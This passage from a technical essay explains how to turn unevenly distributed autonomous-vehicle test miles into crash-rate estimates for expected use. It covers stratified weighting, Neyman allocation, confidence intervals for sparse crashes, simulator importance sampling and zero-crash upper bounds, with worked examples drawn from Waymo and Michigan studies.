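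*Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024) shows how much measured shares can matter. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, all Waymo employees, estimated how often human drivers would crash if they drove where and when Waymo's cars do. They divided three counties into map cells of about 1.27 square kilometres, calculated the human crash rate in each, and weighted it by the cell's share of Waymo's 21.9 million driverless miles up to June 2024. A tester would weight the vehicle's own crash rates by shares of expected use in the same way.

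In San Francisco, the human rate of police-reported crashes rose from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, an increase of 38%, because Waymo drove more in the areas where people crash more often. A separate adjustment for time of day used these shares:

| Time of day in San Francisco | Share of Waymo's miles | Share of human miles (2016) | Human crash rate (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m. to 6 a.m. | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
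| 6 a.m. to 9 a.m. | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
| 9 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
| 3:30 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
| 6:30 p.m. to 3 a.m. | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

Replacing the human shares with Waymo's raises the crash rate by only 7%, even though the two sets of shares look very different, because the crash rates in these slices are fairly close together. The slices are also broad, and the last one combines quiet Tuesday evenings with closing time on Saturday. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, later used finer traffic volumes from the data company Inrix. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2 to 4.8 times the average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends, depending on the place and the kind of crash. Adjusting for both place and time raised the human rate by 41% to 71%. The two studies cover different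 years and areas, so not all of the difference comes from finer slices, but Chen and colleagues had warned that coarse slices could hide the effect.

They could not adjust for severe weather because nobody had data on how much people drive in it. Outsiders often lack even basic mileage figures, since no national rule requires American companies to report how far their automated vehicles drive. For example, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance prices, had to interpolate between the cumulative totals that Waymo chose to publish.

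### Miles, hours or trips

Sources also measure exposure in different units. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) counts how many times per hour a vehicle meets each kind of situation. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) accepts either a frequency or a share of driving time.

The shares must use the same unit of exposure as the crash rates. If the vehicle in the running example averages 10 miles per hour in hard conditions and 30 in easy ones, the 10% of its miles driven in hard conditions take up 25% of its hours. An analyst who multiplied crash rates per mile by shares of hours would get 0.25 × 25 + 0.75 × 1 = 7 crashes per million miles, more than double the correct 3.4.

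The choice between miles and trips also depends on whom the claim is about. A passenger cares about the risk of a ride, but an empty car can also hit a cyclist. Hubbard reports that Waymo's California mileage rose 18% from the second to the third quarter of 2026 while its rides fell 3%, and that 47.9% of the miles had no rider aboard. Jang points out that trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed. Shares calculated from ride records alone could therefore be wrong for nearly half the miles.

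### How much a wrong share matters

In the running example, the crash rate per million miles in expected use is

1 + 24 × (hard share of use)

At a hard share of 10%, this comes to 3.4. If the true share is 15%, it is 4.6, about 35% higher. A developer who knows only that the share is between 5% and 15% should report a range from 2.2 to 4.6, and more test miles won't narrow that range.

The 24 in the formula is the difference between the hard and easy crash rates. If the vehicle crashed 5 times per million miles in hard conditions and 4 times in easy ones, the same error of five percentage points would change the answer by only 0.05. So developers should be most careful about the shares of strata whose crash rates are far from the rest.

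The share of driving done in hard conditions can also change after it is measured. If it rises from 4% in summer to 20% in winter, the vehicle's crash rate rises from about 2 to 5.8 per million miles with no change to the software. An annual average of 3.4 would understate the winter rate.

Expansion changes the shares too. Phoenix accounted for 40% of the driverless miles that Waymo had reported by the end of 2025, but 26% of the miles it added in the same four areas over the next six months. Los Angeles's share rose from 22% to 32%. Freeway driving has changed more abruptly. After the stop in May, Waymo brought it back gradually from the end of July, then stopped it again in November in all five areas that had it (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

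One response, proposed in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020), is to monitor the operational profile while a system is in use, recalculate the upper bound on risk when the profile changes, and run extra tests to bring the bound back down. Peter Popov, one of Zhao's co-authors, instead gives the uncertain shares a probability distribution.

### What weighting cannot repair

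Knowing each stratum's share of expected use exactly doesn't help if the test miles within a stratum are unlike the customers' miles there. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood in the southwest where people crash less than elsewhere in the city. When Chen and colleagues weighted human crash rates by where Waymo drove, the result was below the city average for the early miles and rose well above it as the service spread to the northeast. An analyst with a single stratum for San Francisco streets would have taken the early miles as typical of the whole city, and weighting would not have corrected the mistake.

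Smaller strata reduce this problem but leave fewer test miles in each one. It is better to pick test routes at random from the trips customers are expected to take, so the miles in each stratum are typical of how customers will drive there. Miles from testers who always start at the same depot, or work only office hours, aren't typical in this way.

Weighting also can't account for a condition that nobody listed. A Waymo car tried to pass patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The 180-cell scheme, which sorts driving by city, road type, light, weather and traffic, would count this as ordinary freeway driving. If no test mile had included such a police manoeuvre, the freeway crash rate would not reflect how the car handles one.

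An "everything else" stratum covers miles that fit none of the listed conditions, but someone still has to notice them. Suppose a fleet drives a million typical customer miles and its engineers find nothing in the logs outside their list. By the 3/N formula, at 95% confidence, unlisted conditions could still occur up to 3 times per million miles. If each one caused a crash, they would nearly double the vehicle's rate of 3.4 crashes per million miles.

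## How are unequal test miles turned into a crash rate for expected use?

The weighted rate converts unequal test miles into a crash rate for expected use. If stratum i makes up a share w_i of expected use, and the fleet has x_i crashes there in m_i test miles, the weighted rate is

R = Σ w_i × (x_i / m_i)

where Σ means "add up over all strata". In the running example, where 10% of use is in hard conditions, 25 crashes in a million hard miles and 1 in a million easy ones give a weighted rate of 3.4 per million miles, against a pooled rate of 13.

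Public health statisticians use the same calculation, called direct standardisation, to compare death rates in towns with different age mixes, such as one with many pensioners and one with many students. They have already worked out much of what road testers need to know about its errors.

### Why the test profile drops out

Let λ_i be the true crash rate in stratum i. A fleet that drives m_i miles there has λ_i × m_i crashes on average, so x_i / m_i averages λ_i however many miles the fleet drives. R therefore averages Σ w_i λ_i, which is the crash rate in expected use. This makes R an unbiased estimate, meaning its errors would average out to zero over many repeats of the test. The developer can therefore choose the test mileages without biasing the estimate.

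This requires correct shares and, within each stratum, test miles that resemble the customers' miles. The fleet must also drive some miles in every stratum that customers will use, since a stratum without test miles has no measured crash rate to weight. And the developer can't decide when to stop based on the results, because driving in a stratum until its crash rate looks good will understate that rate on average.

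Each crash in stratum i adds w_i / m_i to the weighted rate. With a million miles in each stratum, a hard crash adds 0.1 per million miles and an easy crash adds 0.9, so the one easy crash accounts for more than a quarter of the 3.4. By chance, there could well have been no easy crashes, which would have made the estimate 2.5, or two, which would have made it 4.3. The developer drove half the miles in hard conditions and recorded many crashes there, but most of the uncertainty comes from the easy miles.

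### How far off the estimate is likely to be

Under the Poisson model, the variance of a crash count equals its average, λ_i × m_i. Dividing the count by m_i divides its variance by m_i², and multiplying by w_i multiplies it by w_i². If crashes in different strata are independent, the variances add up:

Var(R) = Σ w_i² × λ_i / m_i

The square root of this is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. For the 2-million-mile test it is √(0.01 × 25 + 0.81 × 1) = √1.06, or 1.03 crashes per million miles, which is large relative to the estimate of 3.4. The true standard error could be larger, because crashes with a shared cause aren't independent.

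### The best way to split a fixed number of miles

Now give the developer 10 million test miles. One more mile in stratum i lowers the variance by about w_i² λ_i / m_i². If that gain is larger in hard conditions than in easy ones, the developer should move a mile from easy to hard, and keep doing so until the gains are equal. They are equal when m_i is proportional to

w_i × √λ_i

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published the rule in 1934. *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) gives the general form, in which the sample from each stratum is proportional to the stratum's size times the standard deviation of the measured quantity. For crashes, the standard deviation per mile is √λ_i, because the variance equals the average.

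In the running example, the score is 0.10 × √25 = 0.5 for the hard stratum and 0.90 × √1 = 0.9 for the easy one. The best share of hard miles is therefore 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%.

| Hard share of 10 million test miles | Average hard crashes | Average easy crashes | Standard error of the weighted rate (per million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (same as expected use) | 25 | 9 | 0.58 |
| 36% (best split) | 89 | 6 | 0.44 |
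| 50% | 125 | 5 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 225 | 1 | 0.92 |

Moderate oversampling of hard conditions makes the crash rate estimate more precise. A developer who tested in the proportions of expected use would need 17 million miles to match the precision of 10 million at the best split. A developer who chose the half-and-half test only to find faults would still get nearly the precision of the best split.

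In this example, once hard miles exceed about 74% of the total, the estimate is less precise than if the fleet had driven in the proportions of expected use. At 90% hard miles, the standard error is double that of the best split, and the 10 million miles give only as much precision as about 4 million driven in those proportions. The fleet has about 225 hard crashes, far more than it needs for a rate that gets a weight of one tenth in the estimate. It has only about one easy crash, and each easy crash moves the estimate 81 times as much as a hard one.

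For M test miles, the variance of the estimated crash rate is Σ w_i λ_i / M with proportional testing and (Σ w_i √λ_i)² / M with the best split. *Stratified Sampling for Quasi-Probability Decompositions* (2026), a paper on quantum computing, proves that the second is never larger than the first. In the running example, they are 0.34 and 0.196. If all strata had the same crash rate, the two would be equal and oversampling could only increase the variance.

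Neyman's formula also assumes that spending and harm per mile are the same everywhere. That may be roughly true of spending on fuel and drivers' wages, but it isn't true of harm to other people. The best split leads to about 96 crashes, compared with 34 for proportional testing. Proportional testing would take 17 million miles to reach the same precision, but even that would lead to only about 59 crashes.

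Testing in proportion to expected use gives the smallest variance for a given expected number of crashes. In general, if each mile in condition i adds c_i to a total that the developer wants to limit, such as money or crashes, the variance is smallest when m_i is proportional to w_i × √(λ_i / c_i). When that total is the expected number of crashes, c_i equals λ_i, so m_i is proportional to w_i. Oversampling hard conditions can therefore save miles, but it leads to more crashes for the same variance. A developer would have to justify those extra crashes by the faults that the hard miles uncover.

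### Choosing the split before the crash rates are known

To use the formula, the developer needs the crash rates that the test is supposed to measure. But only their ratio matters, and a rough guess is usually good enough. In the running example, the true ratio of hard to easy rates is 25. A developer who guesses 100 will drive 53% hard miles, and one who guesses about 6 will drive 22%. Both get a standard error of 0.47, compared with 0.44 if they had used the true ratio.

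Guessing wrong about which conditions have the higher crash rate does more damage to the estimate. The vehicle described earlier that crashes 2 times per million miles in hard conditions and 5 times in easy ones has a best split of only 7% hard miles. Over 10 million miles, a half-and-half test has a standard error of 0.90 crashes per million miles, against 0.69 for proportional testing, because it oversamples the safer stratum.

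Developers can base their guesses on an earlier version of the software, on human crash rates or on frequent events such as hard braking. A bad guess widens the margin of error but doesn't bias the weighted rate, because it affects only how many miles are driven in each condition, and the weighting corrects for that.

They can also run a pilot, a short first phase whose results decide how to split the remaining miles. Putting the pilot's crash rates straight into Neyman's formula can produce a bad split when the pilot has few crashes. Suppose the pilot has 500,000 miles in each stratum and the easy miles average half a crash. There is then a 61% chance that the pilot has no easy crashes. If so, the estimated easy crash rate is zero, and the formula assigns all the remaining 9 million miles to hard conditions. The final estimate will then include no easy crashes, and it will average 2.5 crashes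 per million miles instead of 3.4.

*When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) studies this problem in experiments that compare a treated group with an untreated one. The variance in these experiments has the same form as the variance for two strata, so the results apply here too. In simulations with pilots of 30 observations, the obvious method had an infinite average loss of precision in six of nine settings, because it gives no further observations to a group that showed no variation in the pilot.

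Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, had already found that a small pilot can be worse than no pilot. With 20 pilot observations from bell-shaped distributions, an even split beats the obvious method unless one group's standard deviation is at least 1.43 times the other's. The ratio in the running example is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which is above that threshold, but Cai and Rafi also warn against the method when extreme values are rare and large. Crash data are an extreme case of this, because nearly every mile has a value of zero. The developer may learn no more from a million-mile pilot than from the dozen crashes in it.

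Yamin's remedy is to respond only to what the pilot has ruled out. With two groups, this means finding the range of standard deviations that fits each group's pilot results and putting the midpoints of these ranges into Neyman's formula. Suppose the road-testing pilot has 12 crashes in 500,000 hard miles and none in 500,000 easy ones. The 95% confidence intervals for the crash rates are 12.4 to 41.9 per million miles in hard conditions and 0 to 7.4 in easy ones. The square roots of these limits give the ranges of standard deviations, whose midpoints are about 5.0 and 1.36. The scores are then 0.10 × 5.0 = 0.50 and 0.90 × 1.36 = 1.22, so the developer should drive 29% of the remaining miles in hard conditions. That is close to the ideal 36%, whereas the obvious method would use the same pilot results to put all the remaining miles there.

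A simpler precaution is to fix a minimum mileage for each stratum in advance. *Optimal Multi-way Decision Trees for Stratified Sampling in Online Controlled Experiments* (2026) includes such minimums, as well as maximums, in the formula for the best split. If the developer reserves 3 million of the 10 million miles for easy conditions, the standard error can't exceed 0.55, even if a misleading pilot leads the developer to assign the other 7 million to hard conditions. That is still slightly lower than the standard error under proportional testing.

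For an experiment with n observations in total, Yamin suggests a pilot of roughly n^(2/3), or about 100 out of 1,000. Applied literally to 10 million miles, the rule gives a pilot of about 46,000 miles. Split evenly, those miles would produce 0.6 crashes on average, too few to guide anything. The rule's guarantee holds only up to an unspecified constant, which matters for events this rare. Road testers would do better to decide how many crashes, or more frequent stand-ins for crashes, the pilot needs.

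Developers can also update the split of test miles continually. *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes a method that updates its estimate of each stratum's spread after every sample and uses it to choose the next sample. A road tester could do this weekly, as far as the weather allows.

In all these designs, including the pilot in the final estimate wastes no miles but biases the estimate slightly towards safety. A stratum that by chance has too few crashes in the pilot gets fewer miles later, so the pilot keeps a large influence on its final rate, whereas a stratum that by chance has too many gets more miles, which dilute the error. The developer can avoid this bias by leaving the pilot out, or by calculating a weighted rate for each phase separately and combining the two in proportions fixed beforehand.

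### Intervals when crashes are few

A plain 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, using the observed rates x_i / m_i in place of the unknown λ_i. It works well with hundreds of crashes but not with only a few, because the interval is symmetric and the uncertainty is not. For example, after one crash in a million miles, a true rate of 4 per million miles is quite possible, but a negative rate is impossible.

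For a simple crash count there is an exact interval. Nobody has found one for a weighted sum of counts, as Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, point out. The standard approximation dates from 1997, when Michael Fay and Eric Feuer proposed using the gamma distribution, a skewed curve that never goes below zero. The analyst needs three quantities:

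- the weighted rate, y = Σ (w_i / m_i) × x_i
- its estimated variance, v = Σ (w_i / m_i)² × x_i
- the largest amount that a single crash could add, κ, which is the largest w_i / m_i

The lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of a gamma distribution with mean y and variance v. The upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of a gamma distribution with mean y + κ and variance v + κ². These larger values come from adding one hypothetical crash in the stratum where a crash has the largest weight, κ. When all the weights are equal, the limits exactly match those of the interval for a simple count.

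In the 2-million-mile test, with 25 hard crashes and 1 easy one, y is 3.4, v is 0.01 × 25 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.06 and κ is 0.9. The lower limit, 1.7, comes from a gamma distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1.06. The upper limit, 7.4, comes from one with mean 4.3 and variance 1.87. The plain interval for the same data runs from 1.4 to 5.4, so it excludes crash rates well above 5.4 that are still consistent with the data.

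### What one empty stratum does to the plain formula

Now suppose the million easy miles had no crashes. The chance of this is 37%, even though the true crash rate on easy miles is 1 per million.

| Hard crashes | Easy crashes | Weighted rate | Plain 95% interval | Gamma 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 4.3 | 1.6 to 7.0 | 2.1 to 8.9 |
| 25 | 1 | 3.4 | 1.4 to 5.4 | 1.7 to 7.4 |
| 25 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 to 3.5 | 1.6 to 5.7 |

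In the bottom row, the plain formula estimates both the easy crash rate and its variance as zero. This amounts to assuming with certainty that the vehicle never crashes in the easy stratum, which makes up 90% of use. The standard error falls from 1.03 to 0.5, although the fleet has driven no more miles. The gamma method avoids this because its imaginary extra crash falls in the easy stratum.

The plain formula's errors tend to make a vehicle look too safe, because its interval is narrowest when the estimate is too low. If a developer reports only an upper 95% bound, the plain formula sets it at the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. That bound should fall below the true rate in at most 5% of tests. With a million miles in each stratum and a true rate of 3.4, it falls below in about 20%, nearly always because no crash occurred in the easy stratum. The corresponding gamma bound almost never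 falls below the true rate, but it is too cautious here, so a developer who uses it has to drive more test miles to support the same claim.

Talih and colleagues compared the gamma method with three versions that give narrower intervals, using death records from 3,147 American counties to generate 10,000 artificial data sets per county. The narrower versions did well when every death counted about equally, but sometimes failed when the standard deviation of the weights w_i / m_i was more than half their average. One test covered deaths from birth defects among Hispanic residents, in counties with 10 to 99 such deaths and very uneven weights. Intervals from a simplified version that American government statisticians use contained the true rate at least 95% of the time, as intended, in only about 73% of those counties. Fay and Feuer's original method met that standard in all of them. In the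 2-million-mile test the standard deviation of the weights is 0.8 times their average, so a road tester should use the original. Nobody has proved that its intervals always meet the 95% standard, but simulations have consistently supported it.

The warning about empty strata still applies to road tests, where a stratum that covers 90% of use can have no recorded crashes and still account for most of the true crash rate. Morris, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of stability of directly standardized rates for sparse data*, simulated death rates for 19 age groups and concluded that the number of groups without deaths made no difference to the accuracy of the intervals. But their method, like the gamma method, allows for skewed counts. Their largest age group also made up only 7% of the standard population, so a group with no recorded deaths could have little effect on the overall rate.

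They also recommend against publishing a weighted rate with fewer than 10 events in total, or using the plain interval with fewer than 100. These minimums are useful, but a road tester who meets them may still have a poor estimate. With 90% hard miles, the 10-million-mile test has about 226 crashes but still a 37% chance of having none on easy miles. At the best split, that chance is below 0.2%.

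### Making danger frequent in a simulator

The weighted rate is a simple case of a more general technique, importance sampling. A researcher draws cases from a convenient mix instead of the natural one, then multiplies each result by

(how likely the case is in the natural mix) / (how likely it is in the mix used for testing)

Hard miles make up 10% of expected use but 50% of the half-and-half test, so each hard crash counts as 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 of a crash. Each easy crash counts as 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 crashes. The weighted total is 25 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8 = 6.8 crashes in 2 million miles, which is again 3.4 per million.

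A simulator can apply the same idea to single decisions by other drivers. Suppose a simulated driver approaching a red light has one chance in 100,000 of running it, and the researcher raises this 3,000-fold, to 3%. If the driver runs the light, that decision gets a weight of 1/3,000, so a resulting crash with the car under test counts as 1/3,000 of a crash. If the driver stops, the weight is about 1.03. Over a whole trip, the simulator multiplies the weights of all the decisions whose probabilities it changed.

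Researchers at the University of Michigan built a full test on this principle, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). At each moment, the simulator multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle might make by the probability that it would lead to a crash, then adds up the results for each vehicle. It makes only the vehicle with the highest total more dangerous, while the others drive naturally. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), gives the settings. The simulator multiplies the chance of a predicted collision by 3,000, capping the result at 10% at intersections and 1% elsewhere.

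*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated version of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which took 936 hours of computing. After reweighting, its crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan, which is 3.00 per million miles.

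Autoware didn't really need importance sampling, because a vehicle that crashes 3 times per 1,000 miles will crash about every 330 miles in ordinary simulated traffic. The technique matters for a vehicle as safe as a human driver, which would crash about once in 330,000 miles. Collecting 100 crashes of such a vehicle would take about 33 million ordinary miles. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which describes the simulator, puts the reduction in miles at a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. That would bring the total down to between 330 and 33,000 miles. The Autoware test shows that the whole procedure can run with a complete driving system, but it can't confirm a reduction of this size for a safe vehicle.

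The crash rate also leaves out some kinds of crashes and driving conditions. Liu and colleagues gave the software the true positions of all other road users, so the rate excludes crashes caused by cameras or laser sensors missing something. The simulated driving took place in daylight, in sunny or cloudy weather, with a 30 mph speed limit. According to the 2025 version, the researchers left out laps in which the car got stuck. One fault they found made the car stop in a small roundabout and stay there, so the rate omits any crash that might have followed. Autoware's developers fixed this fault after the researchers reported it.

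### On a test track

The Michigan team also installed Autoware.Universe in a real Lincoln and drove it around the Mcity test track. The other traffic was virtual, and a computer sent the software the true positions of those vehicles, as in the simulator. The researchers could therefore make the virtual drivers behave dangerously without putting anyone at risk, and could in principle reweight the results in the same way as the simulator results. A track test adds real brakes, tyres and steering, but it can't run faster than real time. The team drove several laps and saw crashes like those in the simulator, but did not report a crash rate.

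Many track tests involve no reweighting, and their results are not crash rates. In a separate part of the study, the team ran Autoware.Universe through set situations in simulation, from easy to very difficult, to see whether it had basic driving skills. It passed 6 of 14 tests. It crashed in 71% of runs when an oncoming vehicle drifted into its lane, and in 2.6% when it turned left across traffic. We can't tell from these figures which situation would cause more crashes on the road. If left turns across traffic were 100 times as common as drifting vehicles, they would cause more than three times as many crashes.

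A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software passed all ten of its runs on the real track, which used a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms. The researchers meant the runs to show that the test is practical, and ten hand-picked cases can't support a crash rate.

### What a road tester can and cannot choose

Choosing the place, time and weather for a road test, such as San Francisco at midnight in the rain, might multiply the crash rate by 10 or 25. But a road tester can't make other drivers run red lights 3,000 times as often as usual. Oversampling on the road therefore saves some miles, cutting 17 million to 10 million in the running example, while importance sampling in a simulator can cut the mileage by a factor of thousands.

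In road tests, people within each stratum behave as they really do, so the analyst doesn't need to know how often drivers run red lights. The weights depend only on the shares of expected use, whereas in a simulator every weight depends on a model of how people drive. If real drivers run red lights twice as often as the model assumes, each simulated red-light crash counts for half as much as it should. Running more simulations doesn't correct this error in the weight. If the model leaves out a behaviour, reweighting can't account for it.

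The Michigan researchers gave simulated drivers a chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while, since inattention is a leading cause of real crashes. They then adjusted the chances of different errors until the simulated crashes resembled real ones in Michigan. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in reality. But the researchers used the same five years of crash records to adjust the model and to check it, so the match shows only that the adjustment worked. To test the model properly, they would have to predict crashes in a city or period that they had not used. It would also help to know whether people drive differently around an autonomous car, as they might if they expect it always to give way.

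Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, object to simulated crash rates because, they argue, data on driver behaviour are too expensive and incomplete to give reliable probabilities for every situation. They propose measuring what proportion of all possible situations are risky for a vehicle, regardless of how often each occurs. They argue that this ranks very safe vehicles in about the same order as crash rates would. This may be a good way to choose between two vehicles, but customers can't use it to work out how often theirs will crash, because it leaves out the operational profile. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) instead tries to improve the model of how road users behave. Its simulator looks up real crashes from similar settings and uses them to guide the simulated road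 users.

One use of simulation doesn't depend on a correct traffic model. A developer can use simulated crash rates as the guesses for λ_i in Neyman's formula, then measure the actual rates on the road. If the simulator is wrong, the developer drives too many miles in one stratum and too few in another, which widens the interval, but the weighted rate still comes from real crashes and real miles.

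## What can be claimed if the hard miles produce no crashes?

Suppose a fleet drives all its test miles, hard and easy, without a crash. The weighted crash rate is then zero for any operational profile, but this doesn't show that the true rate is zero, so the developer needs an upper bound. If the mix of hard and easy miles matched expected use, that bound is about 3/N crashes per mile at 95% confidence, where N is the number of test miles. Bishop and Povyakalo worked out the bound for a mix that differs from expected use.

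### The worst vehicle that fits a clean record

Let p_i be stratum i's share of expected use, n_i the crash-free miles driven there and q_i its true crash rate per mile. (These p_i and n_i are the w_i and m_i of the weighted rate.) The chance of a clean record is

e^−(n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + …)

At confidence 1 − α, we can reject any combination of crash rates that makes this chance smaller than α. The remaining combinations all satisfy

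n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … ≤ L, where L = ln(1/α)

Each term n_i q_i is the average number of crashes such a vehicle would have in stratum i during the test. At 95% confidence, L is 2.996, so a vehicle we can't reject would average at most three crashes in the whole test.

The crash rate in expected use is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …, and the bound is the highest value this can reach within that limit. Think of the three crashes as a budget. Spending one of them on stratum i raises q_i by 1/n_i, which raises the crash rate in use by p_i/n_i. The rate is highest when the whole budget goes to the stratum with the largest p_i/n_i, so

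bound = max(p_i / n_i) × ln(1/α)

In this worst case, the vehicle crashes in only one stratum, the one with the fewest test miles relative to how much the vehicle is used there. Such a vehicle may be implausible, but a test record with no crashes can't rule it out.

The formula is exact for continuous exposure, such as miles under the Poisson model. Bishop and Povyakalo count separate demands, for which its result is slightly too high. The error becomes noticeable when a class of demand has only a handful of tests.

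If the test profile matches the operational profile, every ratio p_i/n_i equals 1/N and the bound returns to 3/N. No other split can give a lower bound, because the shares p_i add up to 1 and the miles n_i add up to N, so the ratios can't all be below 1/N.

### Ten million clean miles

Suppose a vehicle has driven 10 million test miles without a crash, and its customers will do 10% of their driving in hard conditions. If 1 million of the test miles were hard and 9 million easy, the ratio of customer driving share to test miles is 0.1 per million for both conditions, and the bound is 0.30 crashes per million miles. With 5 million of each, the ratio is 0.02 for hard conditions and 0.18 for easy ones, and the bound is 0.54, so the developer who tested five times as much in hard conditions can claim less. Moderate oversampling of hard conditions made the weighted rate more precise when there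 were crashes to count, but with no crashes and a known mix of customer driving, it only raises the bound.

The 0.54 bound comes from the case of a vehicle that crashes 0.6 times per million easy miles and never in hard conditions. Such a vehicle has a 5% chance of driving 5 million easy miles without a crash, however many hard miles the fleet adds. Bishop and Povyakalo express the loss as a smaller number of relevant tests. Here the 10 million miles count as only 5.6 million, which are all 5 million easy miles and about 560,000 of the hard ones. The other 4.4 million hard miles have no effect on the bound.

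A single cell with few test miles can set the bound for the whole test. Sorting the 2 million test miles from the earlier example into 180 cells left about 330 miles in the average snow cell. If one such cell makes up 0.1% of use, the bound on the overall crash rate is about 9 crashes per million miles, six times what 2 million well-matched miles would give. If the cell had no test miles, the clean record would not limit its crash rate.

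Two shortcuts give the wrong bound for the half-and-half test. The first is to calculate a separate bound for each stratum and weight the bounds by use. This gives 0.60, which is safe but too high, because it assumes the worst in both strata at once. With proportional testing across 180 strata, the result would be 180 times the proper bound. Wolfgang Ehrenberger proposed the second, L × Σ p_i²/n_i, which gives 0.49. That is too low, because the formula spreads the budget of three crashes over the strata in proportion to use, and a vehicle with all its crashes in easy conditions would crash more often in use. Bishop and Povyakalo show that the formula is valid only in special cases, such as when the test and use profiles match.

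The gamma method in Fay and Feuer (1997), *Confidence Intervals for Directly Standardized Rates*, gives the same bound, since its one-sided 95% limit with no events is exactly max(p_i/n_i) × 2.996. The method also works when there are a few crashes. In the half-and-half test, one crash in the hard miles raises the bound from 0.54 to 0.56 crashes per million miles, while one in the easy miles raises it to 0.85.

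### Extra tests as insurance

So far we have assumed that the developer knows the operational profile. If the developer doesn't, oversampling can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks, as Bishop and Povyakalo show with a system that passes 3,000 tests. The tests cover five classes of demand in the proportions engineers expect in use. The rarest class makes up 0.2% of expected demands, so it gets only six tests.

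| Tests passed | Actual use | 95% bound on failures per demand |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 in the expected proportions | As expected | 0.0010 |
| The same 3,000 | Rarest class gains 10 percentage points | 0.040 |
| 300 more in the rarest class | Any one class gains 10 points | 0.0023 at worst |
| 300 more in every class | Any one class gains 10 points | 0.0010 at worst |

In the second row, the rarest class grows from 0.2% of use to 10.2%, a 51-fold increase, and six tests say little about it. The simple formula gives 0.051 here, and the exact calculation gives 0.040. With 300 extra tests, the class has 306 and can gain 10 points without raising the original bound. The worst case is then a 10-point gain in the next rarest class, which has 234 tests. (The paper prints 0.0022 for this case, but its formula gives 0.0023, which also fits the 2.3-fold increase in its text.)

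Testing every class 300 more times restores the original bound and protects against use differing from what was expected, but it takes 1,500 extra tests. If use turns out exactly as expected, the full 4,500 tests support a bound of 0.00083, which is weaker than the 0.00067 that 4,500 tests in the expected proportions would have supported.

Engineers need fewer extra tests if they only want to avoid leaving some classes almost untested. Bishop and Povyakalo give the example of 50 very rare classes, each with a minimum of five tests. This adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed to show a failure probability of one in a thousand at 99% confidence.

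The same formula gives a rule for dividing test miles between strata. If the developer can name the highest plausible share of use for each stratum, the fleet can split its miles in proportion to these upper limits. The bound for any profile within the limits is then at most the sum of the limits multiplied by L/N. If hard conditions make up between 5% and 15% of use, the upper limits are 15% for hard conditions and 95% for easy ones, which add up to 1.10. The fleet should then drive 0.15/1.10 of its miles, or 13.6%, in hard conditions, and the bound is at most 0.33 per million.

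| Hard share of actual use | Bound with 10% hard test miles | Bound with 13.6% | Bound with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 15% | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.10 | 0.30 |

(Crashes per million miles, after 10 million clean miles, at 95% confidence.)

The half-and-half test's bound is lower than the proportional test's only if hard conditions make up more than about 17% of use. The half-and-half test makes sense for a developer who knows almost nothing about future customers, because its bound never exceeds 0.60 for any usage profile. A developer who expects a hard share of around 10%, within a few percentage points, needs to oversample hard conditions only slightly to guard against error in that estimate.

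Real driving profiles shift enough to change the bound substantially. Waymo reported 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, 6% of them in Austin. By Waymo's count six months later, Austin accounted for 11% of the miles added in the same four areas. If the miles up to December had been free of some kind of failure, then with each area as one stratum, the upper bound on that failure's rate over the next six months would have been 1.8 times the bound calculated from total miles, as if the fleet had driven only 95 million miles.

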